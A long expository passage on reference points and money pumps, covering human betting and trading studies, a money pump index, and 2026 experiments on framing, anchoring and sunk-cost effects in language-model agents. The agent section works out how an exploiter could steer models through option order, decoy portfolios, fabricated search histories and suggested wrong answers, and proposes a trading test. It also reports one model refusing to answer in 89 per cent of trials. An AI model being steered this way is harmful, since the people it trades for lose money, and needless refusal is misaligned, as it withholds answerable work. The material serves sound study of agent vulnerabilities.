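On that assumption, they used prospect theory to simulate the cost of changing plans. With some settings, a sophisticated person would pay up to 83 cents, or 166 per cent of one stake, to be held to her plan. Some naive people would be better off paying as much as $1 to avoid being offered the bets. These amounts are losses of satisfaction that the theory converts into money, and nobody in the experiment lost such sums.

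### Binding and revisable limits

People were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting if they could set binding limits than if they could stop whenever they liked. Some evidently foresaw that they might not keep to a plan, but they seem to have overrated a weaker form of protection.

In a further experiment with smaller stakes, participants set limits knowing that the limits had an even chance of being binding. They then learned whether their limits were binding and decided whether to start betting. For 149 participants the limits were not binding, so the experimenters would only notify them when they reached one. Of those who reached a limit, 80.7 per cent carried on betting. About 70 per cent of the limits reached were loss limits, and in 56 per cent of those cases the participant kept overriding the limit until the last round.

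Yet revisable limits made people about as willing to start as binding ones did. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". These people fall between the naive and sophisticated agents of earlier sections, since they foresaw the problem but trusted a remedy that didn't work.

A broker that earns a fee on every trade could profit from this without deceiving anyone. Offering limits that customers can revise attracts people who would otherwise stay away, and most of them will keep trading past the point where they meant to stop. Even a well-meant rule might have a similar effect. European regulations require investment firms to tell clients when a portfolio has fallen 10 per cent since the start of the quarter. Heimer and colleagues suggest that clients may take more risk because they expect the warning to stop them, and then ignore it when it comes. Their experiment did not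 test the regulation, and an investor who gets a formal letter from her bank may respond differently from someone betting 10 cents a round online.

### Gambling to break even

Break-even behaviour is taking extra risk after a loss to get back to where one started. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported it in 1990. According to Heimer and colleagues' summary of that finding, people took more risk after a loss only if the gamble gave them a chance to win the money back.

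The square-root value function shows why that chance might matter so much. Suppose a man has lost $100, still compares his total with what he had at the start, and weights outcomes by their actual probabilities. His present position has a value of −20. An even chance of winning or losing another $100 would either bring him back to even or leave him $200 down. He would pay up to $25 to make this bet, although it is worth nothing on average. He would pay no more than 25 cents for an even chance of winning or losing $10, a hundredth as much for a tenth of the stake, because even a win would leave him $90 down.

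A bookmaker could therefore charge the most for bets just large enough to cancel the customer's losses. The customer would lose money on average, but he would have an even chance of winning back most of what he had lost.

Some later experiments found that people take less risk after a loss. In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) reconciled the conflicting results by separating realised losses, which the person has settled, from paper losses, which are still open. People take less risk after a realised loss and more after a paper loss. He argues that people consider a paper loss together with the next gamble, but that realising the loss resets their reference point.

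In the example, settling the $100 loss would make the man's present wealth his new reference point. The same even chance of winning or losing $100 would then have a value of 5 − 10 = −5, so he would refuse it even for free. An exploiter who controls when he settles could use the change:

1. While the loss is on paper, the man pays $10 for the bet.
2. Before the draw, the exploiter has him settle the $110 he has now lost, which moves his reference point.
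3. He then pays $5 to cancel the bet, because losing $5 has a value of −4.5 and keeping the bet has a value of −5.

He is $15 poorer for certain and still has the same $100 loss. Imas's finding makes the two changes of mind plausible, but it concerns how much risk people take and does not show that they would pay both fees.

It also may not hold for every kind of gamble. Heimer and colleagues cite Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, among others, for the finding that people stop chasing losses when the available gambles are negatively skewed, offering likely small gains and unlikely large losses. Such a gamble gives someone who is far behind little hope of breaking even.

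### How fast the reference point moves

Settling a loss may move the reference point at once, but while the loss stays open, the reference point seems to move gradually and incompletely. Lee and colleagues had participants repeatedly decide whether to hold or sell a losing investment, and measured adaptation as the current price minus the participant's reference point. If two people paid $100 for a share and both now treat $80 as their reference point, the one whose share is worth $80 has adapted fully. The other, whose share is worth $50, will adapt fully only if her reference point falls another $30.

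The reference point fell further when the total loss was larger and when the participant had spent longer in a losing position. An exploiter who needs a lower reference point can therefore wait for it to fall, though the tea and coffee cycle would be slow to run on such people.

Earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite found that people adapt more to gains than to losses of the same size. That could leave an investor feeling worse off after a price rises and falls back. Suppose her reference point moves three-quarters of the way to the new price after a rise, and half of the way after a fall. If she buys a share for $100 and it goes to $120, her reference point rises to $115. If the price then returns to $100, her reference point falls only to $107.50. She counts a loss of $7.50 even though the share is worth what she paid, and she may gamble to recover that loss.

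Adapting to a loss does not always make an investor readier to sell, however. Under prospect theory, an investor whose reference point has fully adapted has no special reason to keep a losing investment, so people should sell more as they adapt. But Lee and colleagues argued that among investors who expect the price to keep falling, those who have adapted least should be the most likely to sell, and their experiment supported this. The effect of moving someone's reference point therefore depends on what she believes about the price, and an exploiter may find that belief harder to control.

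### The money pump index

None of this costly behaviour is a money pump. Odean's investors did worse than they could have, but they were not certain to end up with less than they started with. Heimer and colleagues' traders changed their plans, but nobody sold them a position, bought it back and sold it to them again.

Economists have a way to estimate how much an exploiter could have taken from ordinary shoppers if one had been there. Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. It looks for cycles in a household's purchases and expresses the possible profit as a share of what the household spent on them. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example that includes these two baskets of goods, here priced in dollars:

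| | Cost at first prices | Cost at second prices |
|---|---|---|
| Basket bought first | $11 | $7 |
| Basket bought second | $8 | $9 |

The first time, the shopper bought basket A for $11 when she could have had basket B for $8. The second time, she bought B for $9 when she could have had A for $7. Each purchase suggests that she prefers the basket she bought, so the two purchases contradict each other. An exploiter who could trade at both sets of prices would buy A for $7 and sell it to her for $11, then buy B for $8 and sell it to her for $9. He would make $5 on her total spending of $20, so the index is 25 per cent.

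For a longer cycle, the calculation adds up the differences between what the shopper paid for each basket and what the next basket in the cycle would have cost at the same prices. It then divides the sum by her total spending on the baskets in the cycle. The index counts a cycle only if the next basket never cost more than the one she bought at the same prices, and cost less at least once.

A household's score is usually the average over all its cycles, which is hard to compute because even 25 purchases can form over a trillion cycles of ten purchases. Echenique, Lee and Shum therefore used only cycles of two, three or four purchases. Kader's method puts the purchases in a random order, examines a small set of cycles built from that order, and repeats this many times. It gives less weight to cycles that turn up more often. As the number of random orders grows, the estimate converges on the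 true average.

Kader applied the method to supermarket scanner data on 494 households and 375 goods. The purchases of 396 households formed at least one cycle, and the average index for these households was 6.07 per cent. The older approximation gives 6.10 per cent, so leaving out the longer cycles made almost no difference. If the other 98 households count as zero, the average for all 494 is about 4.9 per cent.

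An exploiter would choose the most profitable cycle for each household, though, not a random one. Across the 396 households, that cycle had an average index of 9.4 per cent, and for one household it reached 40 per cent. But even the lower figures assume that the exploiter knows in advance what each household will buy at every set of prices, and can trade at all of those prices without costs. He would also have to keep the groceries from spoiling.

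The figure does not isolate reference dependence. A family that stocks up on coffee one week and buys none the next may appear inconsistent only because it still has coffee at home. Guests, a new diet, a different shopper or a misread price tag could have the same effect. The index counts all such changes as contradictions in a single set of preferences, and scanner data alone cannot show which of them, if any, came from a moving reference point.

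The index can also miss reference dependence that costs a shopper money. Heidhues and Kőszegi's shopper buys shoes worth $100 to her whether they cost $50 or $130, and pays $110 on average. If her other purchases stay the same, her baskets are all identical, so they cannot form a cycle and her index is zero. Measuring how reference points affect the index would take an experiment that moves some shoppers' reference points, for example by announcing a sale, and compares their index with that of similar shoppers who face the same prices without the announcement.

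## Framing, anchoring and loss aversion in language-model agents

People increasingly use language models (the programs behind chatbots) to search, invest and negotiate for them, so an exploiter may be able to make its offers to a program instead of a person. Experiments published in 2026 show that many models make different choices depending on the order of the options, the wording of the rules or the record of earlier work. But none of these experiments shows a model with a reference point that someone could profit from moving.

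A model could get a reference point from its training or from the text it reads before it answers. In these experiments, each test typically starts a new session, so the model owns something only if the text describes it as the owner. Whoever writes that text can change the model's apparent past without trading with it.

### Consistent rankings, inconsistent presentation

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The other seven, all open-weight, were Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Ministral 3 8B, and Qwen3 8B and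 14B.

The models rarely had cyclic preferences. When a model ranked one portfolio above a second and the second above a third, it almost always ranked the first above the third. Four models did so every time, seven did so over 95 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7 per cent of the time. All twelve also favoured portfolios with a higher return and lower risk over portfolios that were worse on both counts. A money pump that relies on cyclic preferences would therefore extract little money from most of them.

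However, Buchanan and Foster calculated these scores after averaging each model's answers over both orders of the options. Order had a large effect when the two options were the same portfolio. Nine of the twelve models chose one of the two options over 95 per cent of the time on average.

Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias toward the first option listed costs nothing, because it appears only when the options are identical. If it also affected nearly identical options, an exploiter could use it. Suppose a model treats being listed first as worth 0.5 percentage points of return. An exploiter could list first a version of the model's current portfolio that returns 0.3 points less. The model would accept it, and the exploiter could repeat this kind of offer, creating a money pump that doesn't depend on a reference point.

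Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two should have made no difference, but it also changed the models' odds of choosing one good portfolio over the other. The average scores correspond to a change in the odds of about 17 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, threefold for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and fifteenfold for Gemma 4. An exploiter could try to change a close decision by adding a bad option.

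A model can also lose money by chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose two portfolios carry the same risk, but one returns 10 per cent and the other 9 per cent. Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that, at the randomness setting used in the study, Gemma 4 would choose the worse one about 20 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 49 per cent of the time. Someone who kept offering Llama slightly worse portfolios could lower its return step by step, even though its underlying ranking never changed.

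### Loss and endowment frames in auctions

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tried more directly to change what a model counts as a loss. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in second-price auctions with three bidders. The prize was worth a different amount to each bidder, between $0 and $49. Since the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the prize is worth to you, whatever the others do. Bidding more risks paying more than that, and bidding less risks losing a prize you could have won at a price below its value to you.

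Under the ordinary rules, the models bid too little, on average $2.67 below the prize's value. Zhu and colleagues then described the same auction in other ways. In a loss frame, they gave the bidder a starting sum equal to the prize's highest possible value and presented every outcome as a loss from that sum. The average shortfall grew to $3.44. In an endowment frame, they also gave the bidder a starting sum and described the payment as a deduction from it. The average shortfall was $3.40.

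Zhu and colleagues note that a naive application of loss aversion predicts the opposite, but the prediction depends on which outcome the bidder treats as the loss. Loss aversion should raise the bid if going without the prize feels like a loss, and lower it if paying does, just as loss aversion made the mug buyer offer only $3 for a mug worth $6 in a free choice. The experiment did not establish which outcome, if either, the models treated as a loss, so the lower bids are weak evidence for or against loss aversion.

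The effects may also be due to chance. The average absolute error rose from $3.13 to $3.73 in the loss frame and to $4.00 in the endowment frame, but neither increase was statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

A seller would have no reason to use either frame, since lower bids reduce the price. A rival bidder could profit by winning prizes the model should have won, but the model would miss a gain without losing money it already had. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made enough errors to study. They report that more capable models already bid close to the prize's value, so changing the description can help them less.

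### Anchors and dead ends in search

Newer models have shown larger effects in a different kind of task. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models that could search a small collection of invented documents and open the results. The people and events were fictional, so the models could not answer from memory.

In psychology, anchoring usually means that a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Xiao and Yu use the term for the influence of the first search result. For example, they asked a model who had directed a fictional symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right name, one supporting a wrong name and one irrelevant document. The misleading document came before the correct one in half the trials and after it in the other half. The model had three actions before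 it had to answer, and could use each one to search or open a document.

Xiao and Yu imitated a sunk cost by giving the model a fabricated record of ten earlier searches that had followed a dead end. They compared this with an equally long record of searches on neutral topics. The model could then take twelve more actions. They counted it as having changed course if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the route that led to the answer.

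| Model | Extra wrong answers when the misleading document came first (percentage points) | Fall in changes of course after a dead end, compared with a neutral record (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 |
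| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 |

The figure for Fable 5 is uncertain because many of its responses were missing. GLM-5's anchoring effect is small partly because the model refused to choose a name in 89 per cent of trials.

Order mattered much less when the models received all the evidence at once instead of searching for it. In that setting, Xiao and Yu detected an effect only in Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. This suggests that the first search result often affects the answer by influencing what a model reads. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong name in none of the 58 trials where it opened a document supporting the right name, and in 43 per cent of the trials where it did not. MiniMax M2.5, however, gave the wrong name in 66 per cent of trials even after opening such a document.

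Neither test involved money or possessions. In the dead-end test, the model had not used up any resources, because the ten fabricated searches did not count against its twelve actions. The prompt also included the instruction "Continue your investigation from where you left off". This instruction gave the model a reason to stay on the dead-end route even if it put no weight on past effort.

Another comparison suggests that the models were not attached to their earlier work. Research on people has linked sunk-cost behaviour to personal responsibility for a failing choice. But when Xiao and Yu described the same searches as either the model's own work or a previous assistant's, they detected no difference in how often any model changed course. The models may just have continued the pattern they were shown.

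An exploiter may have more success changing a model's beliefs. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Xiao and Yu detected no fall for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. A model that accepts a user's wrong answer might also believe a false report of a rival's earnings. A general warning isn't a reliable defence, since telling the models to look for evidence against their leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5.

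### A study that found no sunk-cost effect

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to decide whether to continue a project with poor prospects, and only some prompts mentioned money already invested. In people, mentioning past investment raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, the difference was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and less than 2 points in the other three.

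Bose varied the conditions in three ways. He either named the psychological experiment in the prompt or presented it as a routine task. He used either a textbook scenario or an invented one. He also gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none.

Bose's result does not contradict Xiao and Yu's, because the tasks differ. Bose's prompts stated that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective, so the model only had to act on that. Xiao and Yu's models had to work out for themselves that a route was leading nowhere, and then think of a better search. The work a model had already done could make both steps harder, even without any aversion to wasting it.

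The studies also tested different models. gpt-oss-120B was not among Xiao and Yu's ten, and the effect in the nine that took the dead-end test ranged from none to 63.5 points. Running gpt-oss-120B on the search task and Xiao and Yu's ten models on Bose's projects would show how much the results depend on the model. Telling the search agents that their route was a dead end would test whether they lacked that information or ignored it.

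Bose also tested anchoring in the usual sense, by mentioning a number before asking for an estimate. On general-knowledge questions, the number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's typical answer. On questions about invented quantities, the model answered with almost exactly the number it had seen. That may be sensible, since it had no other information. Xiao and Yu's questions were also about invented facts, but their models could have found more evidence.

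### What might explain the effects

Framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion in language-model agents could come from preferences learned in training, imitation of human writing, recognition of a famous experiment or a response to particular words. An exploiter could use many different offers to take advantage of a learned preference, but would need the right prompt if the effect depended on recognition or wording.

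Bose's framing test is the one the model is most likely to have recognized. The model chose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and the prompt described the outcomes as either gains or losses. People tend to take the sure outcome when they read about gains and the gamble when they read about losses. A moving reference point can cause the same reversal, as in the earlier choice between $50 and an even chance of $100.

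When Bose did not name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the sure outcome, with both gains and losses. When Bose named it, the model took the sure outcome 99.4 per cent of the time with gains but only 37.5 per cent of the time with losses. If it made the same choices when trading without fees, an exploiter could lead it from the sure outcome to the gamble and back in about 62 per cent of attempts, but only after announcing that this was a framing experiment.

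Naming the experiment had an even larger effect on the invented scenario, so the model was not just repeating a textbook answer. It may have learned what such experiments are supposed to find and acted accordingly, or the word "framing" may have worked as an instruction. Bose proposes giving the experiment a wrong name to separate these possibilities, but has not yet done so. He used only one textbook scenario and one invented one, so the larger effect may be peculiar to that pair.

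Imitation seems more plausible in the auctions. GPT-4o stated a plan to bid below the prize's value in 68 per cent of second-price auctions. It did so about as often in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid and bidding low makes sense. The model may have picked up common advice about auctions and applied it to second-price auctions, where it doesn't apply. People in experiments tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, so the model was not copying their behaviour.

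Some effects look like responses to wording alone. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to be averse to risk, the average bidding error rose from $3.20 to $4.71, although the best bid does not depend on a bidder's attitude to risk. In Bose's framing test, describing gpt-oss-120B as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing reversed the effect, and the model gambled more often when the prompt described gains than when it described losses.

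The evidence for learned preferences is strongest for attitudes to risk. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were averse to risk, though to different degrees. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and it applied both accurately to choices it had not seen in training. The training also made it treat identical portfolios almost equally. Training can therefore give a model a consistent preference, but Buchanan and Foster did not test for a reference point, because they did not vary what the model owned or expected.

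A single tendency to be biased would not explain all of these results, since a model that resists one kind of manipulation may still be open to another. In Xiao and Yu's study, MiniMax M2.5 had the largest anchoring effect and no dead-end effect, while GLM-5 had a small anchoring effect and the second-largest dead-end effect.

### A test with real trades

No published study appears to have run a full trading cycle on a language model. Buchanan and Foster warn that a trading partner could drain money from a model with cyclic preferences, but they tested only separate choices, without possessions or fees. A direct test could start with two swaps. The model has $50 and may refuse any offer:

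1. The model reads a record of ten past payments of $100 each. It can then pay $1 to swap its $50 for an even chance of $100 or nothing.
2. If it accepts, it reads a record of ten further periods with no payments. Before the draw, it can pay another $1 to get its $50 back.

The records are irrelevant to the offers, but they could move a reference point that follows past payments. With a reference point of $100, an agent with the square-root value function used earlier values keeping the $50 at −14.1 and the gamble, after the fee, at −11.0, so it takes the gamble. When its reference point falls to zero, it values the gamble at 4.0 and the sure sum, after both fees, at 6.9, so it swaps back and ends up with $48. If the record had shown steady payments of $50, the agent would have refused the first swap.

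Most current models would probably refuse the first swap anyway, because they are risk-averse. The experimenter could raise the prize for each model until it takes the gamble about half the time after a record of steady $50 payments. Small influences are easiest to detect when a choice is that close.

The test also has to allow for random choices. If a model ignores the records and takes the gamble with probability p each time, it completes both swaps with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent, and fees would lower that further. A clearly higher rate would mean that something had changed the model's choices between the two offers.

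With 200 runs in each condition, a rise from 25 to 40 per cent would be over three standard errors, too large to put down to chance. But the amounts and wordings would need to vary between runs. Zhu and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of their models' written bidding plans exactly duplicated other plans, so repeating a prompt adds less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

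Further versions of the test could check other explanations:

| Change to the test | What it would check |
|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the options | Whether the model is choosing by position |
| Replace the payment record with unrelated text of the same length | Whether any extra text has the same effect |
| Name the experiment correctly, incorrectly or not at all | Whether the model is acting out a known result |
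| Replace dollars with an invented currency | Whether the model is relying on familiar examples |
| Turn the model's memory on or off | Whether seeing its earlier trades changes what it accepts |

With memory off, the prompt would contain only the model's current holding, the latest record and the new offer. With memory on, it would also show that the model had just paid to give up the $50 it would now have to pay to recover. The model might then refuse the offer, much as Chu and Chu's participants learned to avoid being pumped. But the prompt would also include the old payments of $100, which could stop the reference point from falling. The experimenter could separate these effects by including past trades without the payment records in one condition, and the payment records without the trades in another.

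If a model completed one round, the experimenter could repeat the offers until it refused. A model that stopped after losing $2 would be much less useful to an exploiter than one that kept paying. The same set-up could test the tea and coffee cycle, in which the trades themselves move the reference point and the exploiter does not need to supply any records.

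## Redescribing a moving threshold as a stable preference over histories

An agent whose threshold moves may not have changed its preferences. In the pump based on reports about a rival, the agent preferred a gamble to a sure 10 after hearing that the rival had earned 12, but preferred the sure 10 after hearing that the rival had earned 9. Holding 10 when the rival has 12 could be a different outcome from holding 10 when the rival has 9. If so, the agent was not choosing between the same two options each time, and one unchanging ranking can contain both preferences.

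Money-pump arguments allow this defence, because Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. The dispute is over what an agent may reasonably care about, and whether the defence could excuse any behaviour.

### Utility over whole histories

To state the defence formally, put the threshold into the description of the agent's situation. In period t, let xₜ be what the agent gets and aₜ its threshold. The next threshold depends on the current one, on what the agent gets, and on outside events zₜ, such as a report about a rival:

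aₜ₊₁ = f(aₜ, xₜ, zₜ)

A history is the full list of results and thresholds. Its utility is

U = u(x₁, a₁) + u(x₂, a₂) + … + u(x_T, a_T)

For the threshold rule, u is 1 when xₜ is at least aₜ and 0 otherwise. U stays the same as the threshold moves.

An agent that maximises the expected value of U and knows how its threshold moves has no reason to abandon its plan. If it found a better way to continue on day 2, it could have included that continuation in its day 1 plan, so the original plan would not have been the best one. This argument requires the agent to weight outcomes by their actual probabilities. A stable ranking of histories therefore doesn't stop Barberis's casino gambler from changing plans, because that change comes from probability weighting.

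Whether the defence excuses the agent in the rival pump depends on which moments matter to the agent. If only the final position matters, the agent compares ending with 10 to ending with 9.50, with the rival at 9 in both cases. Both amounts reach the threshold, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of more money should have kept its 10. But if the agent also values having a chance to beat the rival while the rival stands at 12, its 0.50 in fees bought something it wanted.

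### A habit that the agent foresees

Habit formation is the clearest case of a moving threshold with a stable utility function behind it. Suppose a woman has 63 units to consume over three days. Her habit is half of what she consumed the day before, starting at zero, and each day's utility is the logarithm of her consumption minus her habit. Her best plan is:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
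| Consumption | 12 | 20 | 31 |
| Habit | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Consumption above habit | 12 | 14 | 21 |

She starts low because consuming more early means she needs more later. An extra unit on day 1 raises her habit, so she needs another half unit on day 2 and a quarter on day 3 to stay as far above it. A unit above habit on day 1 therefore takes 1.75 of her 63 units in total, compared with 1.50 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. With logarithmic utility, she allots a third of the 63 units to each day's consumption above habit, including the later consumption it requires. This puts her 12, 14 and 21 units above habit on the three days.

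On day 2 she has 51 units left and a habit of 6. If she works out her best plan again from there, she gets 20 and 31, as before. She therefore carries out her original plan even though her standard has risen.

### A habit that the agent does not foresee

Now suppose the woman is naive and expects her habit to stay at its present level. She is due to receive 12, 20 and 31 units on the three days, and she can change these amounts only by trading with an exploiter. Her utility is logarithmic, so she prefers whichever pair of amounts has the larger product after her habit is subtracted from each.

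1. On day 1 her habit is zero. The exploiter offers her 11 extra units on day 3 for 5 of her units on day 2. She compares 20 × 31 = 620 with 15 × 42 = 630, and accepts.
2. On day 2 her habit is 6, and she expects it to be 6 on day 3 too. The exploiter offers her 5 units now for 12 on day 3. She compares 9 × 36 = 324 with 14 × 24 = 336, and accepts.

She ends up with 12, 20 and 30, a sure loss of one unit. If she had foreseen her habit, she would have accepted the first trade, which raises the true product from 294 to 310.5, and refused the second, which lowers it to 280. The exploiter would then have given up 11 units and received 5.

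Under the redescription, the naive woman's trades are still a mistake. Her utility function ranks 12, 20 and 31 above 12, 20 and 30, so she has done badly by the standard of her own stable preferences. Her error was in forecasting her habit, and her preferences are not at fault. People may misjudge possessions in the same way. Munro and Sugden point out that someone who keeps a mug when offered chocolate might prefer the chocolate almost as soon as he swapped.

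Mistaken forecasts can cause a certain loss even when tastes play no part. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a forecaster who values a bet differently now than it will on average after learning more. If D is the distance between its present probabilities and its average later ones, an exploiter can impose a sure loss of at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's initial wealth. For example, if the forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance now but will give it 50 per cent on average later, D is 0.2 and the maximum sure loss is a sixth of its wealth. The result concerns predictions about the world, so it is only an analogy for someone who mispredicts her own threshold.

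### Does the defence forbid anything?

The main objection is that anyone can defend any behaviour this way. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever history the agent produces and 0 to every other history, the agent maximises its utility even while it hands its last dollar to the exploiter. The dean's candidate could say that he values a full professorship more when he has paid $60 to get it back.

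The philosopher John Broome pressed this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou (2018) sets out his argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He denies that this is a cycle, because staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, his preferences can be ranked without a cycle. But if Maurice may always split an outcome in two, the rule against cycles no longer constrains him.

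Broome replies by restricting the splitting of outcomes. On one version, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. On another, people may describe outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in that way.

Either version requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. This is awkward for anyone who agrees with David Hume that reason can criticise preferences only for being inconsistent with one another. Broome concludes that such a person must accept any pattern of choices.

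Mamou thinks the Humean can avoid that conclusion. Decision theory always assumes that the description it starts from contains everything relevant to the agent. Maurice may say that cowardice matters to him or that it doesn't, but he can't say both. Once he has settled on a description, the rule against cycles applies to it. Decision theory does not determine which description he uses, and Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation to do that.

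A description chosen in advance can rule out some behaviour. The utility function in the habit example rules out choosing 12, 20 and 30 over 12, 20 and 31, and it predicts rising consumption. The defence becomes empty only if the agent's defenders can add new details after seeing each choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly favours keeping the ordinary expected-utility rule and constraining the utility function, though he acknowledges that this may be impractical for some purposes, such as modelling regret.

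Redescription is also a common defence outside money pumps. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine its use against several well-known counterexamples, including some by the economist Amartya Sen. In Sen's case of the polite guest, as Mamou tells it, the guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one. Most people would accept that taking the small apple is relevantly different when it leaves the big one for the host.

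### Testing Broome's restriction on thresholds

Some thresholds that depend on the agent's history easily pass Broome's test. A heavy coffee drinker who goes without gets a headache, so going without is a worse outcome for her than for someone who never drinks coffee. A worker who took out a larger mortgage after a pay rise has a good reason to mind returning to his old salary. The threshold is harder to justify for a worker who received one bonus, spent it, and now considers his normal pay a failure. His disappointment may be real, but it comes from the standard he is trying to defend.

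Comparison with a rival is often a proxy for something else the agent cares about. A fund manager who falls behind a competitor may lose clients, which is a worse outcome. But then the description of the outcome should include the lost clients, and a report that loses her no clients gives her no reason to gamble. If she minds being behind for its own sake, people will disagree about whether that is reasonable. A false report is a simpler case, because if the rival had earned 9 all along, the report of 12 changed the agent's beliefs without changing what either of them had.

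Under Broome's restriction, a difference in wording alone does not justify treating two outcomes as different. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 people to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when programmes with the same results are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody will die to a programme under which 400 people will die. Mamou asks whether "saved" and "not die" really mean the same to the people choosing. If they do, the choices are a plain reversal under Broome's restriction, and redescribing the outcomes cannot justify preferences that let an exploiter profit by switching between the two wordings.

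Even a difference that passes the test may offer only limited protection. Gustafsson accepts that Maurice may care about cowardice, but says that the outcome should then be "staying at home without being a coward", whatever the alternative was. Someone could then offer Maurice a choice between that outcome and mountaineering. If he still prefers mountaineering, his cycle is back and a pump can exploit it. Similarly, someone could offer the fund manager a sure sum and a gamble that both leave her client list intact, then see whether reports about her competitor still change her choice.

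### Sunk costs and an agent with a memory

Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and not on options it has already passed up. He calls this Decision-Tree Separability. In the rival pump, the agent that has bought the gamble can keep it or take 9.50. It can no longer have its 10 for free, so the lost 10 is a sunk cost. Gustafsson holds that it need not be irrational to pay for something you can no longer have for free.

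The past can still matter under this assumption. The woman's habit of 6 affects what 20 units are worth to her on day 2, so it belongs in the description of the outcomes she can still reach, as would a debt or a damaged reputation. Gustafsson excludes only past facts that make no difference to those outcomes, such as the mere fact that a better offer was once available.

An agent that remembers giving up 10 can refuse the exploiter's offer of 9.50 and avoid the certain loss. It then keeps a gamble that, after the first fee, ends in a gain of 13.75 or a loss of 0.25, an average gain of 6.75. The agent now prefers 9.50 to this gamble, so refusing means keeping the option it likes less.

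Gustafsson argues that a dislike of being pumped wouldn't protect the dean's candidate from the revised scheme. If the candidate refuses to pay the first fee, nobody can pump him afterwards, so his dislike doesn't affect his later choices and he will still take the associate post. He therefore knows at the start that he won't keep the full professorship for free, and Gustafsson thinks he should already regard that possibility as lost.

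Gustafsson's argument applies only when refusing a trade has no future benefit, as in his examples, where the agent knows every offer that will ever come. Many people will find the argument too strict because someone who refuses to buy back his own property at a higher price may be protecting himself against future exploiters. But that reason concerns outcomes he can still reach, so the argument doesn't rule it out.

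### Thornley's critique of coherence theorems

Some writers on AI safety have claimed that theorems prove that an agent is liable to choose a strategy worse for it than another available one if it does not act as if it maximises expected utility. In a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem proves this. The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for example, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, and does not cover exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they need further assumptions, which may be false.

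Thornley focuses on the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. The man who couldn't rank the Boston and San Diego jobs violates this axiom, which is how he could end up in the worse-paid Boston job. Mandler's status quo maintenance protects him by keeping him from moving to San Diego. Thornley proposes that he never choose an option he likes less than one he has already turned down, which lets him move to San Diego but not from there to the worse-paid Boston job.

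For an agent with stable preferences, this policy has a great advantage over ordinary resolve. Thornley proves that the policy never requires the agent to choose against a preference, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), knows the offers in advance, and can reason backwards from them.

The advantage disappears when the threshold moves. In the rival pump, the policy requires the agent to refuse 9.50 because it has turned down 10, but with the threshold at 9, the agent strictly prefers 9.50 to the gamble. The policy still prevents the certain loss, but only by making the agent choose against its current preference. Thornley's proof does not cover this case because it uses a single set of preferences for every choice.

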